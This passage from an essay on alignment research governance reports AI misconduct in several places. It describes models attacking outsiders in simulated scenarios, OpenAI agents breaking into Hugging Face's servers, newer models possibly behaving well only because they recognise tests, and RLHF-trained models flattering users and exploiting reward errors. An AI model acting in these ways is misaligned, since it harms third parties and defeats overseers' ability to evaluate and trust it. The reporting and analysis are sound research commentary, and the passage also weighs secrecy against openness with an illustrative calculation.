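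Anthropic's replays tested an earlier stage by restarting the task before the attack. Mythos 5 began attacking 83% of the time, but this fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, similar evidence made little difference, and the model stopped in only 5% of replays. Together, the Anthropic and AISI experiments suggest that the model is much easier to dissuade before it has started attacking. A reader who saw only AISI's experiment might conclude that the model ignores evidence of harm.

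AISI could also compare rival companies' models. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider 60% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 32% of the time. Six of the eight models did so at least occasionally. A closed group at one company might have mistaken a common problem for a fault in its own training.

Newer Anthropic models attacked in at most 1% of trials. But they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or were only better at recognising tests. To explain the original behaviour with confidence, the researchers needed information about Anthropic's training that they did not have. The work therefore needed both the outsiders' broader view and the company's more detailed knowledge.

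### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside checks depend on staff being willing to talk to the people doing them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

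The three researchers dispute this. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

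Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this on the public evidence. The company has not said what information the three mishandled, and the three have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. A company that holds dangerous secrets needs rules about sharing them and has to enforce those rules even against people with good motives.

The episode could weaken outside checks no matter who is right. Employees who are unsure what they are allowed to say will probably tell evaluators less, and the three dismissed employees said they feared that discussion of their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Companies could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, what staff may tell an evaluator. A small closed group that invited a reviewer would face the same problem, and a researcher there who upset the director might have no other team to move to.

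### The spillover from human feedback

Alignment research can also help capabilities, and all of this has to be weighed against that. The most important historical case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on people's choices between pairs of its attempts at a task. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. Nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip, and the researchers hoped the method would help AI learn other goals that are hard to specify.

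It proved very valuable commercially. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That November the company released ChatGPT, which used the same approach. ChatGPT's success drew enormous investment into AI and pushed Google and others to release competing products.

Christiano defended the research in 2023, arguing that companies would soon have found other ways to make language models useful, so the method had not brought powerful AI much closer. He thought that if alignment researchers had avoided it, people would have underestimated what the models could do, and progress would have been more sudden once they found out. He also considered it a necessary first step, because researchers need a basic method that works before they can study where it fails.

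His critics think the effect on investment was much larger than he allowed. Even a few months matter to someone who believes alignment research is already running out of time. They also argue that the method trains a model to give answers that people approve of, which may hide bad behaviour without removing its cause. On that view, the method helped capabilities a lot, while its benefit to alignment was small or even misleading.

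Who is right depends on what investors would have done without ChatGPT, which is hard to know. Christiano's strongest argument is that the method was replaceable. Companies could already improve a model considerably by training it on good answers that people had written, and several had chatbots in development. His critics are right that a delay can matter even if the eventual outcome is the same. The method plainly had a large spillover, but that alone does not show that it did net harm.

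Secrecy would probably not have prevented most of this spillover. OpenAI helped invent the method and used it in ChatGPT, which it could have built without publishing anything. Secrecy might have slowed some rivals, but not Anthropic, because the former OpenAI employees who founded it in 2021 already knew how the method worked. An alignment team that wants to avoid helping capabilities research therefore has to consider how its colleagues, as well as outside readers, might use its work.

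Publication also let outsiders find the method's faults. They showed that it can teach models to flatter users, and that a model trained too hard on predicted approval learns to exploit errors in the prediction. In 2023 about 30 researchers from many institutions published a long list of such problems. These problems are now standard concerns in alignment research, and a company with a successful product would have had less reason to look for them.

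### When closure pays

A simple calculation can show what someone has to believe to favour secrecy. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose one unit of progress is what a typical researcher achieves in a year. An open group produces 100 units of alignment progress, and other researchers build on its results to produce another 50. Its papers also add 10 units to capabilities research. If the group keeps its results secret, it works 20% faster and produces 120 units, but it adds nothing to other researchers' alignment work or to capabilities research.

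| | Open | Closed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment progress | 150 | 120 | 30 lost |
| Capabilities progress from spillover | 10 | 0 | 10 prevented |

The loss equals 30% of what the group would produce by itself in the open. Let R be the harm that a unit of capabilities progress does, divided by the harm that a unit of alignment progress prevents. Closure pays only if 10 × R is greater than 30, so R must be greater than 3. In general, closure pays if

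R > (F − S) / P

where F is the follow-on work, S is the group's speed-up and P is the spillover that secrecy prevents, each as a share of the group's open output. Here that is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.1, or 3. If the speed-up is as large as the lost follow-on work, closure pays even when the spillover does very little harm. If there is no speed-up, R must be greater than 5.

C in Christiano's earlier model compares a month of progress by the whole of each field, so an R of 3 is not equivalent to a C of 3. There are far more capabilities researchers, so each one moves their field forward by less. An R of 3 corresponds to a C of about 300 if alignment researchers are 1% of the total, and about 27 if they are 10%. With the same 10% spillover, his model favours doing no alignment research only when R is above 10. The threshold for keeping results secret is lower because a closed group still does most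 of its useful work.

Rediscovery, leaks and mistakes can all move the threshold:

| Change to the example | Alignment progress lost | Capabilities progress prevented | Closure pays if R is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Capabilities researchers rediscover half of the useful results and keep them private | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Half of the remaining results also leak to them | 30 | 2.5 | 12 |
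| Others rediscover half of the results and publish them | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| A quarter of the closed group's work is worthless because of errors that outsiders would have caught | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| The group shares with a trusted circle, which does half of the follow-on work but lets a fifth of the spillover through | 5 | 8 | 0.6 |

The case for keeping a result secret is weaker if capabilities researchers rediscover it privately, because they then have it while other alignment researchers go without it. A leak to a rival company has the same effect.

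Public rediscovery has the opposite effect in this example. It restores half of the follow-on work and half of the spillover, while the closed group keeps its whole speed-up. The group loses little by staying quiet, though it also protects little. If secrecy does not make the group faster, public rediscovery leaves the threshold at 5, because it halves both the loss and the benefit. The answer therefore depends heavily on the speed-up that MIRI expected but never measured.

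The circle does well in this example because it is assumed to keep half of the follow-on work, most of the protection and all of the speed-up. Closing completely, instead of sharing with the circle, would give up another 25 units of alignment progress to prevent another two units of capabilities progress, which is worthwhile only if R is above 12.5. A circle that leaked more or attracted fewer good researchers would do worse.

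The calculation treats all progress as interchangeable, which Soares would dispute. If alignment depends on a few long problems that people must solve in order, 50 units of follow-on work on easier problems may contribute nothing. A delay to capabilities might then be worth far more than the formula's estimate. But one outside insight into the hardest problem could be worth more than everything else the group does.

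Individual results also vary widely around the averages. The speed-up comes from a general policy of secrecy, so it doesn't affect the decision to release one finished result. Suppose a finding like emergent misalignment leads to follow-on work worth twice the original effort and a spillover worth 1% of it. Withholding the finding is better only if R is above 200. If a new training method leads to follow-on alignment work worth half the original effort and a spillover worth all of it, withholding the method is better once R is above 0.5. People who disagree widely about R could still agree to publish the first result, and many of them would agree to withhold the second if they thought it would stay secret.
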